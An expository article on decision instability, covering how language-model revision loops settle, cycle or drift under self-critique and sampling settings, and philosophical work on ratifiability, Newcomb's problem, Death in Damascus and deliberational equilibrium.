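# Decision instability when AI systems repeatedly revise their own choices

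## Revising a choice, and how a series of revisions can end

Decision instability is the condition in which leaning towards any available act makes another act look better. Philosophers and game theorists have long studied it in idealised agents. It now matters in practice too, because engineers routinely have a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) criticise its own answer, or compare it with other models' answers, and then choose again. A revision loop is any procedure that repeatedly feeds a system's current choice or text back to it and asks for a new one.

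Suppose a software agent has to move a shop's customer database to a new server. It proposes plan A, copying everything in one night. When its operator asks it to criticise the plan, the agent points out that a failure at 3 a.m. would leave the shop offline in the morning, and switches to plan B, moving the customers in batches over two weeks. The operator asks for criticism again. The agent now notes that plan B would require keeping two half-complete databases consistent for two weeks, which plan A avoids, so it goes back to A. Both criticisms are true, and nothing in the procedure prevents another round.

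Robots can repeatedly revise their routes in much the same way. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes "action flip-flop", in which a robot's first step alternates between two nearly equivalent plans while the robot gets hardly any closer to its goal. This happens when the plans' costs are within 1 to 3 per cent of each other, the robot replans frequently, and it has no commitment to the plan already under way.

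The database agent's switching between plans A and B may have an equally mundane cause. If the plans are nearly tied, small accidents of wording could tip the balance each time. Or the operator may only ever ask what is wrong with the current plan. This is a self-undermining evaluation, an assessment that marks an option down because it is the current choice, and it would lead the agent to abandon a good plan as readily as a bad one. Decision instability in the strict sense requires the merits of the plans themselves to shift as the agent leans one way or the other, as they would if an attacker were watching for signs of the chosen plan and preparing against it. All of these causes can produce the same record of alternating choices (A, B, A, B). Much of the evidence on language models consists of such records, which makes it hard to tell which cause is responsible.

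### The loop as a map

Let the state of the loop after round t be x(t) and the revision step be F, so that x(t+1) = F(x(t)). The starting state and F then determine the whole run. For a language model, *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) describes F as two operations. A template P wraps the current text, a(t), in an instruction, and the model turns the result into a new text, so that a(t+1) = LLM(P(a(t))). Such a loop can end in three ways.

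- At a fixed point, the revision step leaves the state unchanged: F(x) = x. Ask for a list of names in alphabetical order, and the second round returns the list that the first round produced.
- In a limit cycle, the loop ends up visiting a set of states in turn, for ever. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase a sentence again and again. Round seven began "In this way", round eight "In this manner", and round nine "In this way" once more.
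- In drift, change continues without settling or returning to earlier states. Tacheny had a small open model summarise a sentence and negate its main idea, fifty times over, and the successive sentences never gathered around any common meaning.

The paraphrase example is not quite a cycle, because round nine also added a word that round seven lacked. Real text seldom repeats exactly, so researchers allow for small differences. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) count a text as an approximate fixed point when, for two rounds in a row, the edits amount to less than 2 per cent of its characters and its word count changes by less than 3 per cent.

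Drift must eventually end in a loop with no randomness and a cap on text length. Only finitely many texts fit under the cap, so one of them must recur, and the sequence repeats from then on. This guarantee matters little in practice because there are too many possible texts for any experiment to exhaust. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a limit of 700 tokens, there are about 10^3500 full-length texts.

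If each round passes on only the latest draft, that draft is the loop's state, and a deterministic loop that returns to an old draft must repeat the drafts that followed it. When each round passes on the whole history instead, the state grows every round, so the loop can return to an old draft and then produce a different one next.

Detecting a cycle requires looking at least two rounds back, because comparing each version only with the one before shows steady change in both a cycle and a drift. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) register an oscillation when an answer equals the one from two rounds earlier but differs from the last. The database agent meets this condition, but a system that tossed a fair coin between two answers every round would also meet it in a quarter of all sets of three consecutive answers. One return to an earlier answer is therefore weak evidence of a cycle.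 A long run of strict alternation is much better evidence, though it doesn't show the cause.

### What a language model does when it revises

When a language model revises a plan, it writes a whole new text, whereas a person usually keeps the plan and changes part of it. The old text influences the new one only by being in the context, the text the model receives as input. For each next token, the model computes a score for every candidate, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws one candidate at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the context and repeats the process, so even a verbatim copy of the old draft is generated anew.

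Temperature, T, controls how randomly the model picks each token. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at T = 1, the split becomes about 69 to 31 at T = 0.5 and about 55 to 45 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the leading token approaches 100 per cent. When "keep plan A" and "switch to plan B" are nearly tied, a model at ordinary temperatures can therefore change its choice repeatedly without changing its assessment of either plan.

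Setting the temperature to 0 should make F an ordinary function, with one output for each input, and in practice it nearly does. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds each. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a round that changed nothing, yet 8 per cent changed again in the last round. A deterministic step cannot leave a fixed point, so some randomness must have remained in the system that served the model. At the default temperature, 44 per cent were still changing in the last round, though only slightly.

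By reducing randomness, a low temperature can steady a model, but it can also leave the model stuck repeating itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open models that write out long chains of reasoning. At temperature 0, one small model got stuck repeating the same string of text in 30 per cent of its responses, compared with 4 per cent for the larger model that had been its teacher. Higher temperatures mostly removed the repetition, but the small model's answers stayed longer than its teacher's. This repetition occurred within single answers rather than between rounds of revision. Experimenters also can't always control the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature setting.

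F includes the wording of the request as well as the model. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, asked GPT-5.1 at temperature 0 to rewrite 230 Java programs for readability, five times in succession. With this request alone, the last round left 92 per cent of lines unchanged. When the request added "especially with respect to identifier naming", the model was still renaming things in about 20 per cent of lines in the later rounds. An obvious reading is that asking for better names presupposes that the present names could be better. Small differences in phrasing can matter even without a visible presupposition of this kind. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a model alter a short program 300 times. A request for a "slightly restructured" program yielded 44 distinct programs on average, and a request for "exploratory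 modifications" yielded 269.

A model that keeps changing its text under one instruction may stop changing it under another. Any statement that a model settles or wavers is therefore about the combination of model, instruction and sampling setting.

### Self-critique, reflection and discussion

The simplest loop has one model criticise and rewrite its own work. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave this method its standard form. The model receives separate prompts to write a first draft, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback. The last two steps alternate for at most four rounds. Each rewrite draws on all earlier drafts and comments, so the loop's state is its full history. This is meant to help the model avoid repeating old mistakes.

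*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, has the model start the task afresh each time and carry over lessons instead of a draft. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short account of what went wrong. The next attempt has that account in its context, usually with no more than two earlier ones. The evaluator can be another language model, a set of program tests, or a signal from the environment. The type of evaluator affects the kind of change to expect, because a failed test gives the model information it lacked, whereas a model rereading its own draft has only the draft.

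The remaining kind is discussion among several models, in which each gives an answer, sees the others' answers, and answers again. The state of the loop is therefore the full list of answers. Deference alone can produce a cycle. If one model answers yes and another no, and each adopts the other's answer at the same time, they swap answers every round and never agree. If they take turns instead, they agree after one step, so the difference comes entirely from the timing of their updates, not their reasons.

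### Matching pennies

Game theory has terms for cases where one choice undermines another. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, heads or tails. The matcher wins one unit from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses one unit to the mismatcher if they differ.

The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If the matcher believes the other player will show heads with probability q, showing heads has an expected utility of q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1, and showing tails has an expected utility of 1 − 2q.

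A best response is the act that does best against what the others are expected to do. For the matcher, it is heads when q is above one half and tails when q is below one half. When q is exactly one half, both acts are worth 0, so either is a best response.

The players now revise in turn, each giving a best response to the coin the other is showing. If both coins start on heads, the mismatcher switches to tails, the matcher follows, the mismatcher switches back to heads, and the matcher follows again. After four moves they are back where they began. This is a true limit cycle, which occurs without noise or a mistake by either player.

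The players can stop revising if each makes a mixed choice, which is a choice to act at random with stated probabilities, instead of a pure choice such as "heads" or "tails". If each player shows heads half the time, neither can do better by changing. This pair of mixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure choices. Players have little incentive to stay at the mixed one, however, because every act is worth 0 against a fair coin. A player who switches to "always heads" loses nothing until the opponent notices.

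Over many rounds, a language model that outputs heads half the time because of its temperature looks like a player making this mixed choice. Changing the payoffs can distinguish the two, because a mixed choice made for strategic reasons should adjust to the new payoffs, while sampling noise might not change.

The same structure can arise with one player if a predictor replaces the mismatcher. A predictor is a person, program or environment whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the agent's choice, and this one shows whichever side of the coin it expects the agent not to show. The closer the agent comes to settling on heads, the better tails looks, and vice versa. Neither pure choice is ratifiable, meaning still at least as good as every alternative given the agent's belief that it will make that choice. The database agent does not face this problem unless someone is forecasting its plan,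 because leaning towards plan A does not make a failure at 3 a.m. more likely.

### Settling, being right and stopping

Discussions of self-correction often confuse whether a loop settles, whether it settles on something good, and whether it stops. Settling depends on the loop's sequence of states. Judging whether the result is good requires a standard outside the loop, such as the correct answer to a sum. Stopping depends on the stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance that ends the loop. A loop can easily settle on a wrong answer or stop before it has settled.

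On school mathematics problems, Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. Only about 75 per cent of the solutions were correct, so the feedback must have approved a wrong solution for at least 19 problems in every 100. Self-revision raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with more than 5 points when the model received outside information about which answers were wrong. These were 2023 models, but any revision loop leaves an answer unchanged when the critic finds no fault, and a critic with the same blind spots as the writer will miss some wrong answers. Extra rounds do not fix this. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated self-correction did not consistently raise accuracy, whether models wrote free answers or picked from a list.

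A loop can also repeat the same step indefinitely. Pipis and colleagues describe a model at temperature 0 that began a probability problem sensibly, then started repeating one statement about the set-up and never moved on.

A series of revisions more often stops without settling, because most procedures cap the number of rounds. With a cap of three revisions, the database agent would deliver plan B, and with a cap of four, plan A. Its final answer depends on whether the cap is odd or even, and gives the operator no information about the plans.

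More elaborate rules can also mislead. The *CyberCorrect* procedure of Wu and colleagues counts a series of revisions as converged when an estimated error score changes by less than 0.05 between rounds. The score can hold steady while the answer changes, and the procedure applies this test before it tests for oscillation. An agent alternating between two equally doubtful answers would therefore be counted as converged after its first switch.

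Sometimes none of the candidates is right. Futurism reported that when people asked ChatGPT for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist, the chatbot offered a unicorn, withdrew it, and went on to a dragon, a shrimp and a squid before returning to the dragon, all in a single reply. Trying more emojis could not have helped, because the only correct answer was that there is no seahorse emoji.

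## Ratifiability: choices that still look best once made

The best-known example of decision instability is a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had looked surprised in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

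Gibbard and Harper turn this into a decision problem by adding an appointment book. Death fills it in weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions of where people will be. The man dies if he is in the city the book lists for him tomorrow, and otherwise he lives. He knows all this and must decide whether to stay or go.

Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the book is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city he chooses. At first he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the book lists Damascus. Going to Aleppo then has an expected utility of 6, against 4 for staying, so he decides to go. But his decision is evidence about what the book lists, although it doesn't change the entry. Once he believes that he will go to Aleppo, he should be 90 per cent confident that the book lists Aleppo, which makes going worth 1 and staying 9. If he then comes to believe that he will stay,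 the two values swap. Armendt (2019) traces the man's beliefs through these reversals in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* and points out that the only new information comes from the deliberation itself.

### Causes and evidence

The man's reasoning follows causal decision theory, which values an act by what it is likely to bring about. List the possible states of the world that the act cannot influence, such as "the book lists Aleppo". The value of act A is then

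U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K),

where P(K) is the agent's present probability for state K, u(A, K) is the utility of doing A in that state, and the sum runs over all the states. Evidential decision theory replaces P(K) with P(K | A), the probability of the state given that the agent does A. On that theory each city is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 from start to finish. The man regards them as tied, and leaning towards one of them changes nothing.

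Despite this apparent advantage, the usual objection to the evidential theory is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left the box empty.

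With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, evidential decision theory values taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*, the main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

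### Jeffrey's test

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory, wanted it to recommend taking both boxes without appealing to causes. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he proposed that agents should make ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if it selects "an act of maximum estimated desirability" (that is, expected utility), judged by the probabilities the agent expects to have after finally deciding on that act.

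Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, turns this into a formula. Act A is ratifiable if and only if, for every available act B,

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A), where U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K).

To test option A, the agent supposes that it has settled on A, updates its beliefs about the world accordingly, and uses those beliefs to compare A with its other options. When it evaluates an alternative B, it combines B's payoffs with the probabilities it gets from supposing A. Option A is ratifiable if it is still best or tied for best.

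Skyrms points out that the formula works only after someone separates acts from the states that those acts cannot influence. That separation is a causal judgement, so Jeffrey did not manage to do without causes.

The number of ratifiable acts varies by problem. Newcomb's problem has one, Death in Damascus has none, and Skyrms's "Nice Demon" has two. In Nice Demon, a demon forecasts whether the agent will choose act 1 or act 2, then sets the payoffs. If the forecast is right, the agent gets a payoff of 1 for act 1 or a payoff of 2 for act 2, and if it is wrong, the agent gets nothing. This is a coordination problem because the agent and the demon both do well when the act matches the forecast. The table gives the values for a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time.

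| Problem | Act the agent expects to do | Value of that act | Value of the other act | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | No |
| Newcomb | Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Death in Damascus | Stay in Damascus | 1 | 9 | No |
| Death in Damascus | Go to Aleppo | 1 | 9 | No |
| Nice Demon | Act 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Nice Demon | Act 2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | Yes |

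An agent who keeps reconsidering Newcomb's problem in this way will settle on taking both boxes, because expecting to take both gives no reason to switch. An agent facing the Nice Demon could settle on either act, including the one that pays half as much. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) holds that only act 2 is rational there, so passing Jeffrey's test is not enough to make a choice rational.

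In Death in Damascus, both cities can fail the test even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the book is right with probability r, the city the man expects to be in is worth 10(1 − r) and the other is worth 10r, so both fail when r exceeds one half. If the man prefers one city to the other, the predictor has to be more accurate before both fail. Reed Richter discussed versions of this kind, in which the man would rather not travel. If the journey takes 2 units off the value of leaving, staying in Damascus is ratifiable as long as 10(1 − r) ≥ 10r − 2, so r can be as high as 0.6. A weak predictor can therefore make both options fail only when they are otherwise nearly tied.

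The test can also distinguish decision instability from other causes of wavering. The database agent's choice of plan is not evidence about whether a server will fail, so P(K | A) = P(K), and each plan has the same value whichever one the agent expects to carry out. The better plan is therefore ratifiable, and if the plans are tied, both are. The same holds for any finite set of options when the choice carries no information about what determines the payoffs. If an agent in this situation keeps alternating, the cause must be a tie, noise or a faulty method of assessing the options.

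Genuine instability can also arise from a change in what the agent values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Anna Kusser and Wolfgang Spohn with showing that carrying out an option may change how much the agent values the outcomes, even if it doesn't change their probabilities. A self-undermining evaluation can produce a similar pattern, but it changes only the scores that the plans receive.

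### Is it irrational to choose an unratifiable act?

An unratifiable choice looks defective because the agent will want to undo it as soon as she believes she will go through with it. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) adopts the maxim, from Edith Piaf's song, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. The case against unratifiable acts can be made in four steps.

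1. If act A is unratifiable, an agent who comes to believe that she will do A will judge some other act better.
2. She can work this out before she chooses.
3. To choose an act and then judge another one better is to regret the choice.
4. Nobody can rationally choose an act while knowing that she will regret choosing it.

It follows that nobody who has thought the matter through can rationally choose an unratifiable act.

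The first step restates the definition. The claim about foresight is stronger than it looks. Skyrms proved that if an agent knows that she will maximise expected utility, and also knows how she will break any ties, she must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. Death in Damascus has no such act, so the man cannot know both that he will maximise expected utility and how he will break ties. He can still see that he will regret whichever city he chooses, which is all the argument requires. "Regret" has a narrow meaning here. Someone who loses a sensible bet may be sorry about the result and still think it was right to bet. The man regrets his choice before he knows the result, purely because the choice is evidence about what is written in the book.

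Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, rejects what he calls the strong No Regrets principle, the claim that nobody can rationally choose what she knows she will regret. In Death in Damascus, the principle rules out going to either city. The man has to be somewhere tomorrow, and he made no mistake that got him into this position, yet the principle implies that he cannot avoid acting irrationally. Even if some situations leave no rational choice, the principle is useless to anyone in them, because it rules out every option for the same reason. Joyce sees nothing wrong with foreseen regret when every option would bring it. Skyrms suggests that someone who sees that no act is ratifiable "may as well forget about ratifiability" and take the act with the highest current expected utility.

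Joyce's weak No Regrets principle forbids an act that the agent knows she will regret, but only when some alternative would bring no regret. It rules out taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because taking both brings no regret in the relevant sense. It permits either city in Death in Damascus and either act in the Nice Demon.

The weak principle has trouble with the Shell Game, a three-option problem that Weirich takes from Skyrms. The predictor is certain to be right and randomising is impossible. Option A pays 1 when the predictor expects it, and the other two would then have paid nothing, so A is ratifiable. B pays 10 when expected and C pays 20. Neither is ratifiable, because when the predictor expects one of them, the other would have paid at least 100. The weak principle therefore requires choosing A. Weirich thinks the rational choice is C, and it is hard to see why a person should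 give up a certain 19 units to avoid wishing they had chosen differently.

Comparing what A and C pay when the predictor expects them is risky, however, because the same kind of comparison in Newcomb's problem, $900,000 against $101,000, favours taking one box. Weirich's solution is to limit which alternatives count against an option. A better alternative counts only if no series of improvements leads from it back to that option. Taking both boxes counts against taking one, because somebody who expects to take both has no reason to go back. B does not count against C, because somebody who switches from C to B will then see C as better. The agent chooses the surviving option that pays most when the predictor expects it. This gives both boxes in Newcomb's problem, act 2 with the Nice Demon and C in the Shell Game.

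More recent proposals measure how badly each option fails the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett separately proposed comparing U(A | A) − U(B | A) with U(B | B) − U(A | B) and choosing the option with the larger difference. In the version of Death in Damascus where the journey costs 2 and the book is right 90 per cent of the time, staying scores 1 − 7 = −6 and going scores −1 − 9 = −10, so by this rule the man should stay. Jack Spencer objects that the proposal can forbid an option the agent will in fact take and that has better prospects than all the others, given the information that taking it provides.

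### The Murder Lesion

In 2007 Andy Egan used unstable problems to argue that causal decision theory is false. In one, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a trained shot and thinks she would probably hit. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and trembling hands at the critical moment.

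In one version of the case, Joyce supposes that 30 per cent of people in Mary's position have the lesion, and that everyone who has it misses while everyone else hits. Seventy per cent of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. Before deciding, Mary puts her chance of having the lesion at 30 per cent, so shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is better than the 0 for not shooting. But 75 per cent of people who shoot have the lesion, so if Mary expects to shoot, shooting is worth −5.

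Egan argues that causal decision theory cannot be the correct theory of rational decision because it endorses an irrational act. He holds that it is irrational to choose the option that you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, and Mary should expect that if she shoots. He reports that the people he consulted shared his intuition that she should refrain.

Armendt answers Egan with what he calls the Simple Response. Under causal decision theory, Mary should shoot only while she believes she probably lacks the lesion. When she notices that she prefers shooting, she gains evidence that she will shoot and therefore that she has the lesion. Once she thinks she is more likely than not to have it, she should refrain. On this response, Egan holds the theory to its earlier recommendation after the beliefs that supported it have changed.

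Armendt attributes Egan's intuition to following Mary's reasoning for one step and then stopping. Nothing in the example justifies stopping there. If Mary now expects to refrain, she should consider that only 12.5 per cent of people who refrain have the lesion. Shooting is then worth 7.5 and looks better again, so refraining is no more ratifiable than shooting. Egan's premise would also rule out both options in Death in Damascus, because the man confidently expects whichever city he chooses to be the worse one. Arif Ahmed has raised a similar objection, that Egan's analysis rules out every option when extended to certain other problems.

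Armendt defends a theory that keeps changing its recommendation against the charge that it should never have made the first one. A human adviser, Armendt argues, is at fault for wavering for no discernible reason, but not for changing advice as relevant information arrives. This seems right as a defence of each recommendation taken singly, but it leaves Mary's action dependent on when she stops deliberating, much as a cap on the number of revisions determined which plan the database agent delivered. Armendt accepts this, holding that if Mary's deliberation ends, she should do whatever her current beliefs favour, and that no single act is right for every deliberator. Someone who recognises the pattern after a step or two can simply pick an act.

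Joyce agrees that the theory determines how Mary should evaluate her options at each moment, but denies that she should always act on that evaluation. She should first consider all the freely available evidence, including evidence about what she is inclined to do. This leads to the idea of a deliberational equilibrium.

Replacing causal decision theory with a more stable theory may also mean giving up a plausible principle. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow starts from a principle that orthodox causal decision theory satisfies. If your choice has no causal influence on whether an event happens, and two options are equally rational supposing it doesn't happen, you can compare them just by asking which is better supposing it does. Gallow argues that, given a few minimal assumptions, any theory that accepts this seemingly harmless principle will face unstable choices.

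### Tossing a coin, and a penalty for doing so

The man in Damascus could toss a coin to decide whether to stay or go. If Death can't predict how it will land, and the man expects to toss it, he should think the book is equally likely to list either city. Staying, going and tossing are then all worth 5, so tossing is ratifiable. Tossing also raises his chance of survival from 10 to 50 per cent. Harper recommended this kind of solution in the 1980s, as part of a general rule that the agent should choose the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility.

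In 1985 Weirich described a variant in which this fails. As Armendt recounts it, if the man used a random method, Death would know, ignore the appointment book and find him wherever he was, so tossing the coin is worth 0. If the man expects to toss it, he would do better to pick a city himself, so no option is ratifiable.

A much smaller penalty for tossing the coin, say 0.1 units, would have the same effect. When the man expects to toss it, each city is still worth 5 and tossing is worth 4.9, so he would rather go to either city without tossing. Tossing with no penalty only ties with the two cities, so any penalty makes it worse. Skyrms adds that a demon might predict the outcome of the randomisation, and concludes that we cannot assume a ratifiable act exists.

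Harper regarded problems without free randomisation as pathological and saw no need for a rule to cover them. Weirich disagrees, because some choices in these problems still seem more rational than others and a general rule should identify them. Armendt has some sympathy with both sides, since forbidding or penalising randomisation is a restrictive condition to impose on an agent, but adding a coin to a problem that didn't include one may mean solving a different problem.

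A free and unpredictable coin doesn't always help either. Joyce shows this with the Murder Lesion, assuming that the toss has no connection with the lesion. If Mary expects to let a fair coin decide, her chance of having the lesion is still 30 per cent. Shooting is then worth 4, refraining 0 and tossing the coin 2, so tossing is unratifiable because she would rather shoot. Changing the odds wouldn't help, because any mixture of the two acts is worth less than 4. Expecting to toss the coin made the two cities equally good in Damascus, but it doesn't make Mary's options equally good, because the toss gives no evidence about whether she has the lesion.

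## Deliberational equilibrium: when changing one's mind comes to rest

Mary's leanings, unlike a coin toss, are evidence about whether she has the lesion. So there may be a degree of confidence, between being sure she will shoot and being sure she won't, at which neither act looks better to her. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process that moves towards such points, most fully in his book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990).

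### Deliberation as a revision loop

If thinking about a decision produces no new information, the agent can calculate expected utilities once and take the best act. Skyrms (1992), in *Equilibria and the dynamics of rational deliberation*, models decisions where thinking does produce new information. The agent starts undecided, calculates expected utilities, moves towards the act that looks best, and recalculates using what the move revealed.

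At any moment the agent has a probability for each available act, which measures how confident she is that she will end up doing it. Skyrms calls this set of probabilities her state of indecision. A round of deliberation has three steps.

1. She adjusts her beliefs about the world to fit those probabilities. For the man in Damascus, P(book lists Aleppo) = P(book lists Aleppo | he goes) × p(go) + P(book lists Aleppo | he stays) × p(stay).
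2. She uses these beliefs to calculate the causal expected utility of each act. The average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the acts, is the utility of the status quo. It is what she expects to get if she stops deliberating now.
3. She raises the probability of acts that are better than the status quo, lowers the others, and returns to step 1.

Skyrms leaves the size of the adjustment open and requires only that the rule "seek the good". According to Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, this means that the rule raises an act's probability only if the act is better than the status quo, and that it raises the total probability of all such acts. One rule of this kind adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium:

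new p(A) = (k × p(A) + gain(A)) / (k + sum of gains)

Here gain(A) is the amount by which the utility of A exceeds that of the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, calls the constant k an "index of caution", because a higher k makes the agent move more slowly towards acts that look better.

A deliberational equilibrium is a fixed point of this loop. All rules that seek the good have the same fixed points, which are the states where no act is better than the status quo. In these states, every act with nonzero probability has the same value. If one act has all the probability, the condition is equivalent to Jeffrey's test, so being certain of a ratifiable act is one kind of deliberational equilibrium.

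Mary has no ratifiable act, but she has an equilibrium. On Joyce's figures, she starts 28 per cent confident that she will shoot. Shooting looks better, so her confidence rises. When it reaches 60 per cent, her chance of having the lesion is 50 per cent. Shooting and refraining are then both worth 0, so she has no reason to raise or lower her confidence.

Pacuit reports a theorem that at least one equilibrium exists if the agent's beliefs about the world change continuously with her state of indecision. Harper makes the stronger claim that a rule that seeks the good "will lead to" an equilibrium. Death in Damascus shows that this holds only if the steps in deliberation are small enough.

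### Large steps and small steps

Suppose the payoffs are still 10 and 0 but, for simplicity, the book is always right. Let p be the man's probability of going to Aleppo, which is then also his probability that the book lists Aleppo. Going is worth 10(1 − p), staying is worth 10p, and the status quo is worth p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

Suppose he starts at p = 0.3 with k = 10. Going is worth 7, staying 3 and the status quo 4.2, so only going beats the status quo, by 7 − 4.2 = 2.8. His new probability of going is (10 × 0.3 + 2.8) / (10 + 2.8) = 0.453. After the next round it is 0.480, and it keeps moving towards 0.5 in smaller and smaller steps.

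With k = 1, the same gain of 2.8 takes him to (0.3 + 2.8) / 3.8 = 0.816, which is an overshoot. Staying is now worth 8.2 and going only 1.8, so in the next round he moves back to 0.133.

| Caution | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| k = 3 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| k = 1 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

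At k = 3 he overshoots by less each time and eventually settles. At k = 1 he ends up in a limit cycle between about 0.11 and 0.89.

The boundary between settling and cycling is k = 2.5. When p is close to 0.5, each round multiplies its distance from 0.5 by about 1 − 5/k. This factor is 1/2 at k = 10 and −2/3 at k = 3, where the minus sign means he lands on the other side of 0.5. At k = 2.5 it is −1, and below that the overshoots grow until they reach the cycle. The two values in the cycle satisfy p(1 − p) = k/10. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, no such cycle exists when k is above 2.5.

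The boundary of 2.5 depends on the scale of the payoffs, because k is in the same units. If survival were worth 100, the boundary would be 25. With the original payoffs and a book that was right only 90 per cent of the time, the boundary would fall to 2, because each change in the man's leaning would be weaker evidence about the entry. Wolfgang Schwarz's online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), includes Death in Damascus among its examples and advises users to try a higher k if they don't reach an equilibrium.

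Armendt points out that the oscillation disappears altogether if the man adjusts his beliefs continuously. To get from 0.3 to 0.8 he would have to pass through 0.5, where both gains are zero and he has no reason to go on. Discrete steps can also be sure to converge if they shrink suitably over time. (With several players revising at once, even small steps can go round in circles.)

The form of the rule matters as well as its speed. Another of Skyrms's rules, the Darwin dynamic from evolutionary game theory, multiplies each act's probability by the ratio of its utility to that of the status quo. With payoffs of 10 and 0, it moves the man from any starting probability except 0 or 1 to 0.5 in a single round. If both payoffs were 10 units higher, a round starting at 0.30 would move him only to 0.36. Adding the same amount to every outcome shouldn't matter to a rational agent, so the rule's speed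 depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero on the utility scale.

At the other extreme, k = 0 puts all the probability on whichever city currently looks better, so the man decides on Aleppo, then on Damascus, then on Aleppo again. A revision loop that passes on only the latest plan works in the same way, because it can't represent a state such as "60 per cent plan A". Faced with a real predictor, such a loop could alternate for ever where a more gradual deliberator would settle.

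Large steps alone don't produce a cycle in this model. If the database agent's choice carries no information about what will go wrong, the utilities of its plans stay the same from round to round. The better plan then gains probability at every k, and if the plans are tied, the probabilities don't change.

Smaller steps remove the cycle but leave the decision as unstable as before. Leaning towards either city still makes the other look better to the man, and this is what brings him back to 0.5 whenever he moves away from it.

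### What to do at the equilibrium

At p = 0.5 the man has stopped changing his mind, but he still has to be in one of the two cities tomorrow.

Arntzenius treats the equilibrium itself as the decision. He calls it a mixed decision, by which he tentatively means the degrees of confidence an agent has in her possible acts at the end of rational deliberation. He doesn't mean a decision to randomise, because people seldom have a chance device whose odds they can set. He concedes that the resulting theory is odd, because it sets a standard for how confident an agent should be in her acts but not for the acts themselves. It does let him keep his no-regrets maxim, since an agent in equilibrium doesn't regard any alternative as better.

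Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, raises a practical difficulty. Schwarz wants decision theory to supply instructions for building an ideal agent, and those instructions have to produce behaviour, but an agent can correctly arrive at 50 per cent confidence in each city without having gone to either.

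Joyce thinks an agent should choose from equilibrium, because he wants her to use all the freely available evidence first. In his 2012 account, which Armendt summarises, an agent who is not at equilibrium should keep deliberating, because her deliberation is still producing such evidence. At equilibrium, the remaining acts are tied and she may break the tie however she likes, with or without a coin. Joyce (2009) is wary of treating the equilibrium as a randomised act, partly because people can often ignore the result of a randomising device.

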